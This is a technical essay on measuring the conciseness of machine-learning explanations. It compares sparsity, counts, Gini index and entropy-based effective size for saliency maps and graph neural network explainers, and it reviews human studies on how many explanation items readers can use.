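Klotz and colleagues give an example in which a conciseness score ranks the worse explanation higher. A model labels an aerial image as forest, and forest covers nearly all of it. One explainer, Occlusion, covers patches of the image and measures how much the model's confidence falls. Its map highlights the whole forest. Another, LRP, passes the model's output score back through the network to the pixels, and its map highlights a small area. The conciseness score is the Gini index, where higher means more concise. The broad map scores 0.08 and the compact one 0.47, although Klotz and colleagues consider the broad map accurate and easy to read and the compact one misleading. Random maps averaged 0.19 on the same dataset, so even they tend to score higher than the broad map.

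This objection applies equally to ratios, counts and any other measure that rewards an explainer for selecting fewer pixels. If these scores came from hard masks, the broad mask would contain 92 per cent of the image's 14,400 pixels, or 13,248, and the compact one 53 per cent, or 7,632. The compact map would still score better if we used counts.

Part of the trouble is that size is counted in pixels. The broad map is easy to read because a person sees one forest rather than thousands of pixels. If the elements were regions of land cover, the map's size would be 1. Klotz and colleagues suggest adjusting conciseness scores for the size of the target class, which would give another kind of ratio, such as the highlighted area divided by the area of forest. This ratio requires an accurate map of the forest, and it assumes that a good explanation covers all of it.

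But a model doesn't have to use the whole forest. Klotz and colleagues note that a class can fill an image while only a small region contains the information needed to classify it. On this dataset, Occlusion did slightly better than LRP on both of their faithfulness tests (0.75 against 0.69, and 0.68 against 0.66). This is weak support for the broad map, since the figures are averages over many images and the tests work poorly when a class fills the image, because removing a few patches of forest still leaves the model plenty to use. No conciseness score, whether a count or a ratio, can show which map is right.

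### The best size varies between graphs

*EiG-Search* argues against choosing one size or one sparsity for a whole dataset. Its example is a model that detects whether a molecule contains at least one NO₂ group. Nitrobenzene has one such group and p-dinitrobenzene has two. If we ignore hydrogen, the molecules have 9 and 12 bonds, and each group contains two bonds. Highlighting every group takes two bonds in the first molecule (a sparsity of 0.78) and four in the second (0.67), so no single size or sparsity fits both.

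Whether the explanation for the second molecule needs four bonds depends on the test. One NO₂ group is enough for the model to predict "yes", so two bonds pass the sufficiency test. The necessity test requires that removing the explanation changes the prediction, so the explanation has to include part of each group.

A longer explanation isn't always more faithful either. Suppose NO₂ groups are evidence for one class and carbon rings for another. Removing the NO₂ groups lowers the probability of the first class. Removing part of a ring as well takes away evidence for the second class, so the probability of the first may go back up. *EiG-Search* therefore ranks the edges, tries nearly every possible cut-off, and keeps the one with the largest Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−. In the paper, adding this search to five other explainers improved their scores on all three datasets tested. Some of that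 gain comes from choosing each explanation's size with the same score used in the comparison.

This evidence counts against making every explanation the same length, but not against an upper limit. A limit of ten bonds allows an explanation of two bonds for nitrobenzene and four for p-dinitrobenzene. The top-*k* rule with *k* = 10 returns ten bonds even when two would be enough.

### Three separate questions

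Much of the disagreement between counts and ratios comes from using one number to answer three questions: whether a person can read the explanation, how selective the explainer was, and whether the explanation is as short as it can be while staying faithful. The four examples in the table assume we know the smallest size that passes the chosen faithfulness test.

| Explanation | Size | Sparsity | Smallest faithful size |
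|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 bonds | 3 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 10 of 12 edges | 10 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 100 of 1,000 edges | 100 | 0.90 | 6 |
| 501 of 1,001 votes | 501 | 0.50 | 501 |

Size is the right measure of how much there is to read in an explanation, and sparsity is the right measure of how selective it is. To find out whether an explanation is longer than necessary, we have to compare its size with the last column. The ten edges may be readable, but they are most of the graph, and seven are unnecessary. The 100 edges are selective, but 94 are unnecessary. The 501 votes are too many to read, but no explainer could return fewer without changing the form of the explanation.

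The smallest faithful size is usually the hardest of these numbers to find. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* distinguishes an explanation with nothing redundant from one of minimum size. Suppose bond A alone guarantees a prediction, and so do bonds B and C together. The pair B and C contains nothing redundant, since neither is enough alone, but it is twice as long as the shortest explanation. Confirming the minimum requires ruling out every shorter set, and *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* notes that this is often intractable.

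One shorter explanation that passes the same test is enough to show that an explanation is too long. Sarvmaili compared a learned ranking of edges with a random one. On the BBBP dataset, the learned ranking kept 8.6 per cent of the edges on average, compared with 18.2 per cent for the random ranking. But on COX2_MD the learned ranking kept 9.2 per cent and the random one only 8.5, so for at least some molecules the learned explanation wasn't the shortest. Planted answers can also be too long. In BA-Shapes, where the planted answer is a house shape, Himmelhuber et al. found that for several types of node, a triangle or a square led to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house. A triangle has half as many edges as the house, so an explainer that returns the planted answer may be returning twice as many edges as the prediction requires.

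## How many items a reader can use

To decide whether a ten-edge explanation is short enough, we need a *reading budget*, the largest number of elements we can expect the intended reader to inspect and use. Researchers most often cite seven, plus or minus two. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) cite it in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* as the number of "cognitive entities" people can handle at once, and they count an explanation as sparse if it has no more than five to seven features.

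The number seven comes from a 1956 article on memory and perception by the psychologist George Miller, who reviewed two kinds of experiment. In one, people hear a list of digits, letters or words once and repeat it immediately. They usually manage about seven items. In the other, people hear a single tone and have to say which tone from a known set it was. They start to make mistakes when the set has more than about six tones. Miller suspected that both results were near seven only by coincidence.

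Miller also argued that the memory limit applies to *chunks*, units that a person already knows. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan argued that seven was too high even for chunks. People often rehearse a list silently or group its items as they hear it, and in experiments that prevent both, they remember only about four.

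Neither limit applies directly to a diagram. In a memory experiment, the list is gone by the time the person has to answer, but a chemist looking at a molecule with 12 highlighted bonds can check them one at a time and return to any of them. Memory matters more when the reader has to hold several elements in mind together, for example to add up eight contributions to a score. If the reader can consider the elements separately, a longer explanation mainly takes more time to read.

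No limit clearly applies, so researchers have picked very different ones. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviews 100 methods for generating counterfactual explanations. Most of the researchers who developed these methods don't specify how many changes a good explanation should have. Among the few who do, some assume one or two and others assume between 8 and 30.

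Assumptions in recent papers on concepts vary just as much. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, examine at most the five most common explanations of a model's behaviour, because they consider hundreds impractical for an analyst. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, expect a person to be able to check a few dozen concept names but not thousands. *Clarity* (2026) describes a study that showed people at most 70 concepts at a time to avoid overwhelming them. That limit still allows some very cluttered explanations. For one photo with 13 relevant concepts, one model in the paper selected 20 concepts, 10 of them correct, and another selected 54, 11 of them correct.

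### What happens as the list gets longer

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations of several lengths on people. The model in the study labels photos of scenes, such as bedrooms. Each explanation lists concepts, such as "bed" and "sofa", each with a positive or negative weight. The score for a class is the sum of the weights of the concepts that appear in the photo.

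The study had 125 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw one kind of explanation, which contained either 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example images. For each of ten photos, people in the concept groups ticked the concepts they could see, and everyone guessed which of four classes the model had predicted.

| Explanation | Median time per photo | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Accuracy in predicting the model's output |
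|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | 11.6 seconds | (no concepts) | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time and missed more concepts, but the predictions were about as accurate. (For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the concepts a person ticked gave the highest score to the class the model actually output.) One possible reason is that missing one concept out of 32 changes the score less than missing one out of eight. The study may also have been too small to detect a difference. If the four groups were equal in size and the reported spread is between participants, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 17 percentage points or more in prediction accuracy.

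Ramaswamy and colleagues then showed participants how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model's output, and asked which they would prefer. The most popular choice was 16, with 33 per cent, followed by 8 (28 per cent) and 32 (21 per cent). Only 6 per cent chose 64.

From these results, Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts. The preferences reasonably support that limit, but the data don't show a threshold at 32, because the recognition task stopped there and recognition fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32. Sixty per cent of participants chose 16 or more concepts, so the study isn't evidence that people prefer fewer than 16. Eight concepts gave the best recognition and the fastest answers, but no clear advantage in predicting the model.

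Lage and colleagues got a similar result with rules. Their participants used a list of rules to work out which foods or medicines would suit an alien. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy. The researchers used aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The list had 2, 5 or 10 lines and stayed on the screen while people answered. After the researchers removed those who failed the practice questions, 59 people remained in the food version and 69 in the medicine version.

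Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, so a list of ten lines took eight or nine seconds longer than a list of two. Lage and colleagues write that this effect was statistically significant only for foods, but the p-value in their table is much smaller for medicines. People also rated longer lists as slightly harder to use. The number of lines had no significant effect on accuracy.

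Length may still affect accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people who found a list difficult probably slowed down rather than guessed. They also excluded the people most likely to struggle. Still, participants coped with ten lines, which is more than Miller's range allows. This fits the idea that when an explanation stays in view, extra length mostly slows readers down.

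The kind of question mattered more than the length of the list. Lage and colleagues sometimes asked what the system would recommend, and sometimes whether changing one fact about the alien would make a recommendation right or wrong. The second kind of question took 14 seconds longer to answer for foods and 21 seconds longer for medicines. An explanation short enough for one question may therefore be too long for another, even for the same reader.

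### Short explanations don't always improve decisions

An explanation can be easy to read without helping anyone make a better decision. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The model they saw had either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Only some participants could see the weights, while the rest saw just the predicted price. The two models gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the model was presented.

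In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow the model's predictions significantly more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. Following the model more closely would have helped, since its estimates for typical apartments were better than the participants' own.

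Seeing the weights even made one kind of mistake more likely. The model gave a large weight to bathrooms, so it priced the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same results. In the fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference almost disappeared. The researchers think the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself.

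The participants who saw eight features with their weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, and their own price estimates were the least accurate among participants who had a model to help them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but it held in both of the first two experiments. Eight is well within Miller's range, the usual rule of thumb, but these participants still had trouble. The results probably differ from those of Lage and colleagues because the tasks differ. Predicting a price from eight weights takes eight multiplications and a sum, which is more work than finding the right line among ten.

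People don't always prefer the shortest explanation. Keane and colleagues describe studies by a group at the University of Ulm in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changed features much higher than those with only one. But the number of changes may not have been the reason. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Förster, Klier and colleagues, 2020), one of the group's studies, asked 164 people to judge explanations from several methods and found that concreteness, coherence and relevance were decisive.

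Changing a second feature can make a counterfactual more coherent. Förster, Hühn and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing Users' Reality*, give the example of a teenage loan applicant who has already worked full-time for ten years. An explainer could produce this applicant by changing only the length of employment. If it also changed the age, the explanation would be longer but the applicant would be believable.

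Lage and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which longer explanations had other advantages. In one, more complete explanations of a recommendation system helped people understand how it worked. In another, very detailed explanations from a medical decision aid increased people's trust in it, but also made them rely on it too much. Short explanations reduced this over-reliance but also lowered trust somewhat. The medical example is a good reason not to set a budget by asking people which length they trust or like most.

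Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared people's ratings with seven automatic metrics, including the number of changed features. They call this number sparsity, so a lower value means a shorter explanation. 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals on qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. The correlations between metrics and ratings were generally weak and varied a lot between the three datasets. But each dataset had only 25 or 30 explanations, enough to detect strong correlations reliably but not moderate ones. The study doesn't support using a low count to predict that people will like an explanation, though length could still have a moderate effect.

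### The missing evidence on graphs

Most of these experiments used lists or tables, and there is very little evidence about how many edges people can use. Röber, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, note that hardly any experiments compare different subtypes of explanation with users. *GnnXemplar* (2025) reports a rare survey that does, for graph neural networks (GNNs). Participants saw two explanations of the same GNN, one as a written rule and one as a subgraph, and compared how easy they were to interpret. The survey kept the content of the two as similar as possible to test the format, and wasn't designed to measure how many edges people can use.

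Papers on GNN explainers therefore have to assume that shorter explanations are better. *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025), for example, counts the nodes in each explanation on the grounds that smaller explanations are easier to interpret. The limit of ten edges in *GraphFramEx* is also an assumption.

Results for lists might not apply to graphs, because edges connect to each other. A reader can follow ten edges in a row as a single route, but has to find ten edges scattered across a large network one by one and work out whether they are related. Both explanations have size 10, but the second is likely to take much longer to read.

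### Grouping

Six of the nine bonds in nitrobenzene (again ignoring hydrogen) form a ring, two are in the NO₂ group, and one connects the group to the ring. Someone who has never studied chemistry sees nine lines, while a chemist is likely to see two familiar parts, the ring and the NO₂ group, with a link between them. So an explanation that highlights all nine bonds could contain too many items for a novice and still be easy for an expert to read.

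The classic evidence that experts group things in this way comes from chess. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces stood in random places, the master did no better than the beginner, because there were no familiar arrangements to recognise.

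Naming a group doesn't help a reader who doesn't already know it. In a separate experiment, Lage and colleagues tested rules that repeated the same combination of conditions. Each participant saw some lists that spelled out the combination every time and others that defined it once and then referred to it by name. People took about 8 seconds longer with the named version for foods and 13 seconds longer for medicines. Each additional combination, named or not, added about 6 seconds, compared with about 1 second for an extra ordinary line in the earlier experiment.

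Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. They also cite a study in which familiar intermediate concepts sometimes made a program quicker to follow. A familiar concept probably saves readers work because they don't have to learn it first. An explainer can't make a long explanation short enough to read just by inventing labels for parts of it.

Grouping can also make a smaller explanation harder to read. If an explainer returns only five of the six bonds in a ring, a chemist can't read them as "the ring" and may wonder why one is missing. Including the sixth bond would probably help the reader if it doesn't change the faithfulness score.

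It therefore makes sense to set a budget in groups that the reader recognises. But different readers recognise different groups, so a published result should also give the number of individual elements. For example, a chemist and a programmer can both judge the length of an explanation described as "nine bonds, which form a ring, an NO₂ group and a link".

### Choosing a budget and testing it

The evidence doesn't support one number for everyone, but it does suggest a way to choose a number for a particular use.

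1. **Decide who will read the explanations, and find out what they see as one item.** Show a few of these readers some sample explanations and ask them to describe what they see. If chemists keep saying "the ring", the ring is one item for them.
2. **Write down the question that the reader has to answer.** If the reader has to combine all the items at once, as in the apartment experiments, Cowan's limit of about four is a sensible place to start. If the reader can check the items one at a time, start from the time available.
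3. **Estimate how many items fit into that time.** Time a few readers on explanations of two or more lengths, then calculate

Budget = (time available − starting time) / time per item

The starting time is how long a reader takes to get oriented, regardless of the explanation's length. The median times reported by Ramaswamy and colleagues fit this pattern well. Going from 8 concepts to 32 added 28.8 seconds, or 1.2 seconds per concept, which leaves a starting time of 7.8 seconds. With these figures, the expected time for 16 concepts is 27.0 seconds, and the actual median was 27.5. A reader with 30 seconds per photo could read (30 − 7.8) / 1.2, or about 18 concepts.

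Other tasks would give very different results. Suppose a fraud investigator has two minutes for each suspicious transaction, needs 20 seconds to get oriented, and takes 15 seconds to look up the record behind each edge. The investigator then has time to check (120 − 20) / 15, or about six edges.

A budget calculated this way is only a first guess, because it doesn't account for how well people use what they read. At 16 concepts, participants in the photo study missed almost 40 per cent of the concepts present. The next step is a pilot that tests several sizes. For the fraud investigator, these could be 3, 6 and 12 edges, with a fourth condition that gives no explanation. All four conditions should use the same mix of transactions.

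It helps to build the longer explanations by adding edges to the shorter ones, so that they differ only in length. Each version also needs a faithfulness score. Investigators may do badly with three edges because the model relied on a fourth that they never saw, in which case their performance doesn't measure how many edges people can use.

The pilot should measure people's decisions and how long they take. It should include cases where the model is wrong, because the apartment experiments found problems there that didn't show up on ordinary cases. Asking people which length they prefer is also useful, but preference alone shouldn't determine the budget. The budget is the largest size that readers can get through in the time available without making worse decisions. If they do just as well with fewer edges, the explainer doesn't have to use the whole budget.

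A small pilot can't find the exact limit. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a pilot to decide how many people to include in their first experiment, which had about 250 in each condition. In the photo study, prediction accuracy had a standard deviation of roughly 24 percentage points. With that much variation, a study needs about 90 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two explanation sizes.

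Few companies can spare hundreds of fraud investigators for a test, but they can learn more from a small group if every investigator works with every explanation size, on different transactions and in a varied order. Each person's results can then be compared across sizes. A pilot with ten investigators might still show that 12 edges are too many, but it is unlikely to show whether six is better than seven. A budget from such a pilot should be stated with its test conditions, for example "six edges, for a fraud investigator with two minutes per transaction".

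## How to turn importance scores into a count

A reading budget is only useful if the size of an explanation is known. But many explainers return a soft mask, whose scores have to be turned into a count. The count depends on the units counted and the threshold that separates important scores from unimportant ones. Some measures of size use the scores directly and need no threshold.

### Choosing the unit

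Suppose an explainer picks out the NO₂ group in nitrobenzene and the bond connecting it to the ring. The explanation's size is four atoms or three bonds, and the bond count becomes six if a program counts each bond once in each direction.

Amara and colleagues address the double counting by defining two versions of the top-*k* rule. The directed version keeps the *k* highest-scoring directed edges, and the undirected version keeps *k* connections. The undirected version suits molecules because bonds have no direction. For payments or citations, the direction is informative, so each directed edge should count as one element.

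An explainer may score the two directions of a bond differently, so treating the bond as undirected requires a rule for combining the two scores. If one bond scores 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores 0.6 both ways, the first ranks higher by maximum and the second by average. Papers should report the rule, because it can change which bonds end up in the explanation.

Researchers also convert scores between nodes and edges to compare explainers that score nodes with explainers that score edges. Funke and colleagues split each edge's score equally between the two nodes it joins, and *BAGEL* does the same. Amara and colleagues instead give each edge the average score of its two nodes.

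These conversions can change an explanation's size. If the three bonds in the nitrobenzene example score 1 each and every other bond scores 0, splitting each bond's score equally between its two atoms gives the nitrogen atom 1.5, and 0.5 each to the two oxygen atoms and the carbon atom next to the group. Averaging the atoms' scores to get back to bonds gives the original three bonds 1 again, but the two ring bonds at that carbon atom now score 0.25, so the explanation has grown from three non-zero bonds to five. Counting in the unit that the explainer scored is safer.

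Node features also make the count ambiguous. In Cora, a network of scientific papers joined by citations, each paper has 1,433 features that describe its words. ZORRO selects some nodes and some features, and its explanation consists of every selected feature of every selected node. An explanation with five nodes and 15 features has a size of 20 if we count selections or 75 if we count individual values. Funke and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting nodes and features separately. They leave the feature entry blank for explainers that don't score features, although those explainers in effect keep all 1,433.

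The unit also limits which explanations an explainer can return. *GStarX* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces an explainer that scores nodes. For one mutagenic molecule, it selected only the oxygen atoms of the NO₂ groups. When the GNN received just those atoms, its probability for "mutagenic" was 0.234 higher than for the whole molecule. With the complete NO₂ groups, which chemists regard as the correct answer, it was 0.143 higher. An explainer that selects bonds could not have returned the oxygen atoms alone, because every bond in the group includes the nitrogen atom.

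#### Coarser units

A coarser unit usually lowers the count but doesn't necessarily reduce the reader's work. For example, dividing a 120 × 120 pixel image into 16 square blocks gives 900 pixels per block. If 40 important pixels lie in four of the blocks, an explainer that selects blocks returns four elements instead of 40. But those blocks contain 3,600 pixels, and the reader can no longer tell which part of each block mattered.

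Text has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues discuss a sentence that calls something "good-natured" and "not a bad way to spend an hour". They consider "good" and "not a bad" the important parts. The explanation's size is then either four words or two phrases, though people read the same text either way. Phrases are arguably the better unit here, since "bad" alone would suggest the opposite of what the sentence means. But if a phrase can have any length, an explainer could return the whole sentence as one phrase and report a size of 1.

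Language models process text as *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. Explainers such as those Dhaini and colleagues tested score each token. If a model splits an unusual word into three tokens, the word can add three to the explanation's size, even though a person reads it as one word. Adding up the scores of each word's pieces, then counting words instead of tokens, would fix this.

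#### Different kinds of change

Counterfactual explanations can mix several units, such as replaced atoms and removed bonds. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* argues that combining these into one distance is misleading, partly because many explainers can only add or delete edges. The paper instead reports three separate scores, for edges, atom types and bond types. (It describes edge sparsity in words as the share of edges changed, but its formula subtracts that share from one, so a score of 1 means that no edge changed.)

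The paper's results on the Benzene dataset show that a single score can miss much of what a counterfactual changes. The dataset labels molecules by whether they contain a benzene ring. The paper's own explainer often changed the predicted label by swapping one atom in a ring, for example carbon for nitrogen. About 75 per cent of its successful counterfactuals added or removed no edges, so a distance based on edges alone would be zero for them.

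UCExplainer, another method in the comparison, had a perfect edge score of 1.000 on the same dataset. But in the version that could also alter bond types, it left only 46 per cent of the atom types and 37 per cent of the bond types unchanged. A reader who saw only the edge score would think it had barely changed the molecules.

The three scores are still ratios, and they can also hide differences. On a dataset of mutagenic molecules, the explainer C2Explainer added or removed an average of 139 edges for every 100 in the original graphs. The formula would give a negative number, so the paper reports zero. An explainer that changed exactly as many edges as the graph had would get the same score. Counts don't have this limit. They also allow a report such as "one atom replaced, no bonds changed", which is more informative to a chemist than "one change".

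### Choosing the cut-off

Once the unit is settled, a soft mask needs a cut-off to become a hard one. Amara and colleagues describe three rules:

- **Sparsity:** keep a fixed share of the edges, starting with the highest scores.
- **Threshold:** keep every edge that scores above a fixed value.
- **Top-*k*:** keep the *k* highest-scoring edges.

The table below shows made-up scores from two explainers, A and B, for a molecule with ten bonds. They rank the bonds identically, but B's scores are half as high as A's.

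| | Bond 1 | Bond 2 | Bond 3 | Bond 4 | Bond 5 | Bond 6 | Bonds 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 each |
| Explainer B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 each |

Now suppose a second molecule contains the same ten bonds, with the same scores, and ten more that hardly matter. A gives each of the extra bonds 0.02, and B gives each 0.01. The three rules keep the following numbers of bonds:

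| Rule | A, 10 bonds | B, 10 bonds | A, 20 bonds | B, 20 bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity of 0.70 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Threshold of 0.50 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Top-*k* with *k* = 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With a fixed sparsity, the size depends on the dataset, because a larger molecule gets a longer explanation. With a threshold, it depends on the explainer, because some explainers give higher scores than others. Only the top-*k* rule gives the same size in all four cases.

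#### Problems with thresholds

Dividing each explainer's scores by its highest score would remove the difference between A and B. Bonds 1 to 4 would then pass a threshold of 0.50 for both. But this doesn't help if the explainers' scores are distributed differently. For example, if an explainer gave every bond nearly the same score, all of the bonds would pass.

Another option is to use the mean score as the threshold, but *BAGEL* found that this can produce very long explanations. In one experiment, GNNs classified movie reviews as positive or negative, with words as the nodes. People had marked the passages that justified each label, an average of 165 words. GNNExplainer, a popular method that learns a soft mask, returned 168 words on average for one type of GNN and 410 for another.

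The cut-off seems to have caused much of the problem. On a measure that compares the selected words with the passages people marked, GNNExplainer got 0.54 for the first GNN and 0.35 for the second. But on a measure that uses its importance scores without a cut-off, it got 0.46 and 0.45. It ranked the words about equally well for both GNNs, but the mean threshold selected too many words for the second.

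In another *BAGEL* experiment, on citation networks, the mean was so low a threshold that almost every node in the computation graph passed, possibly because the mean included nodes outside the computation graph, whose scores would be zero.

#### Problems with top-*k*

The top-*k* rule also has weaknesses. If elements tie for the last place, the choice between them is arbitrary. In the example above, keeping eight bonds means choosing two of the four that score 0.10, and another run might choose a different two. The rule can also include elements that hardly matter to reach *k*. Amara and colleagues reduce this problem a little by including only edges with positive scores in their hard masks. If only four edges score above zero, a limit of ten returns four. But this doesn't help with the many explainers that give every edge at least a tiny positive score.

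A threshold can adapt the count to the input, which is useful when one molecule has a single NO₂ group and another has two. A sensible approach therefore combines the rules by setting a maximum size and dropping any element that scores less than, say, half the highest score. With a maximum of six, both explainers in the example would return bonds 1 to 4 for both molecules. The fraction is still a choice, so it needs to be reported, ideally with results for one or two alternatives.

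#### Testing the explanation after the cut-off

Whichever rule researchers use, they have to test the explanation that remains after the cut-off. D4Explainer, one of the methods in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, checks whether its counterfactuals change the prediction while their edges still have fractional weights. A real molecule can't have a fraction of a bond, so the paper removed edges with weights below 0.5 and then ran the classifier again. UCExplainer needed a similar step because it sometimes gave an atom several types at once. Without this second test, researchers could report the faithfulness of the soft mask alongside the size of the hard one, although the two masks are different explanations.

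### Measuring graded scores without a cut-off

A cut-off discards information. In the example above, keeping four bonds treats the first and fourth as equally important and ignores the fifth, whose score is a third of the first's. Two measures use all the scores instead, but one works like sparsity and the other like a count.

#### The Gini index

Dhaini and colleagues use the Gini index to measure how strongly an explanation concentrates on a few tokens. To calculate it, sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest, call them *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and write *T* for their total. Then:

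Gini = 1 − (2 / (*n* × *T*)) × Σ *x*ᵢ × (*n* − *i* + ½)

The last factor is ½ for the highest score, 1½ for the second highest, and so on. Suppose *k* elements score 1 and the rest score 0. The total is *k*, and the sum is

½ + 1½ + … + (*k* − ½) = *k*² / 2

Putting these into the formula gives

Gini = 1 − (2 / (*n* × *k*)) × (*k*² / 2) = 1 − *k*/*n*

This is the sparsity of a hard mask with *k* elements, so the Gini index also depends on the length of the input. In one example from the study, the model has to identify the gender in the sentence "She is cynically false about her childhood". If an explainer gives equal weight to "She" and "her" and none to the other five words, the Gini index is 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. In a sentence twice as long, the same two words would give 0.86.

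This matters less for Dhaini and colleagues' comparison on this dataset. Each sentence about a woman has a matching sentence about a man that differs only in the gendered words, so the two are about equally long. It would matter if someone used the Gini index to compare explanations of short messages with those of long articles.

#### Effective size

The other measure starts from entropy. Divide each score by the total so that the results, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, add up to 1. Then:

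Entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ × ln *p*ᵢ

Effective size = e^entropy

If *k* elements share the weight equally, each has *p* = 1/*k*. The entropy is *k* × (1/*k*) × ln *k*, which equals ln *k*, so the effective size is *k*. Elements with a score of zero add nothing to the entropy, so the effective size is *k* whether the input has 20 elements or 20,000.

Funke et al. and *BAGEL* both report the entropy itself. Funke et al. call it the "effective explanation size", but it is on a logarithmic scale, where doubling the number of equally important elements always adds 0.69. Exponentiating the entropy converts it to a number of elements, which is easier to interpret.

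The table below does this for the feature scores Funke and colleagues report for a common type of GNN on three citation networks. Gradient scores are a simple baseline, and the ZORRO figures come from the stricter of the two settings they tested.

| Dataset | Features available | GNNExplainer | Gradient scores | ZORRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1,433 | about 1,430 | 59 | 15 |
| CiteSeer | 3,703 | about 3,680 | 66 | 13 |
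| PubMed | 500 | about 498 | 82 | 13 |

GNNExplainer's scores on Cora were almost uniform, so readers could learn very little from them about which features mattered. The scores had an entropy of 7.27, which is hard to interpret without knowing that the maximum for Cora's 1,433 features is ln 1,433, also 7.27.

The published numbers are averages of entropies, so the figures in the table are not ordinary averages of effective size. Suppose one explanation has two equally weighted features and another has 50. Their average entropy is ln 10, which gives an effective size of 10, but their mean size is 26. Calculating the average effective size requires exponentiating each explanation's entropy before taking the mean.

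Zhang and colleagues also used entropy to check whether their explainer's scores were sparse. On MUTAG, the scores had an entropy of 2.24, which corresponds to about 9 atoms sharing the weight equally. The entropy would be 2.86 (about 17 atoms) if all the nodes shared the weight equally, and 1.47 (about 4 atoms) if only a quarter of them did. Nine atoms is about half of a typical MUTAG molecule, so a chemist might not find the scores very selective, although Zhang and colleagues concluded that they are sparse.

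#### When effective size is misleading

Effective size is exactly *k* only when *k* elements share the weight equally and everything else scores zero. Suppose that one element out of 1,000 has half the weight, and the other 999 share the other half equally. Then:

Entropy = ½ × ln 2 + ½ × ln 1,998 = ½ × ln 3,996

Effective size = √3,996 ≈ 63

There is one important element here and a faint background, but no natural group of 63 elements. The Gini index isn't much more helpful, because its value of 0.499 is about the same as for a hard mask that keeps 501 of the 1,000 elements.

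The background also makes effective size depend on the length of the input. If *m* background elements share half the weight, the effective size is 2√*m*, so it is about 20 for 99 of them and 200 for 9,999. The example with ten and 20 bonds shows a milder version of this. Explainer A's scores have an effective size of 7.3 in the smaller molecule and 9.0 in the larger one, because each of the ten extra bonds has a small score. If the extra bonds scored exactly zero, it would stay at 7.3. The Gini index rises from 0.43 to 0.65, so the same change makes the explanation look longer by one measure and more concise by the other. (Explainer B gets the same results as A, since neither measure changes when all the scores are halved.)

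One way to detect a faint background is to report how many elements are needed to reach different shares of the total weight. In the example with 1,000 elements, one element is enough to reach half the weight, but reaching nine-tenths takes 801. Another way is to set very small scores to zero before calculating the effective size. This brings back a cut-off but makes the result less sensitive to noise.

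Some explainers give an element a negative score if it counts against the prediction. Positive and negative scores can then add up to zero, as 1 and −1 do, which makes it impossible to divide by the total. Researchers can instead use absolute values to measure how many elements had an influence in either direction, or calculate separate effective sizes for the positive and negative scores. The two approaches can give quite different results, so researchers need to report which one they used.

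Papers also define entropy differently, so it is important to check which definition a paper uses. Amara and colleagues report a "mask entropy", which they define as the entropy of the distribution of score values. Under this definition, entropy is high when edges differ in importance and low when most have similar importance. Ten edges with identical scores would have an entropy of zero, whereas the entropy that Funke and colleagues use would be ln 10. But when Amara and colleagues discuss their results, they take high entropy to mean that ten edges have almost the same importance, which contradicts their definition. Exponentiating their figures might therefore not give the number of important edges.

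A reliable effective size is useful for describing a heat map or checking whether an explainer distinguishes between elements at all. It doesn't show which elements to look at, so an investigator who needs six edges to check still needs a hard mask.

### Counting connected pieces

Layout matters as well as size, since scattered edges are probably harder to follow than a single route. The number of connected pieces measures how scattered the edges are. A piece consists of a selected edge, every selected edge that shares a node with it, every selected edge that shares a node with those, and so on until there are no more to add. If the elements are nodes, two selected nodes are in the same piece when an edge joins them or a chain of selected nodes connects them.

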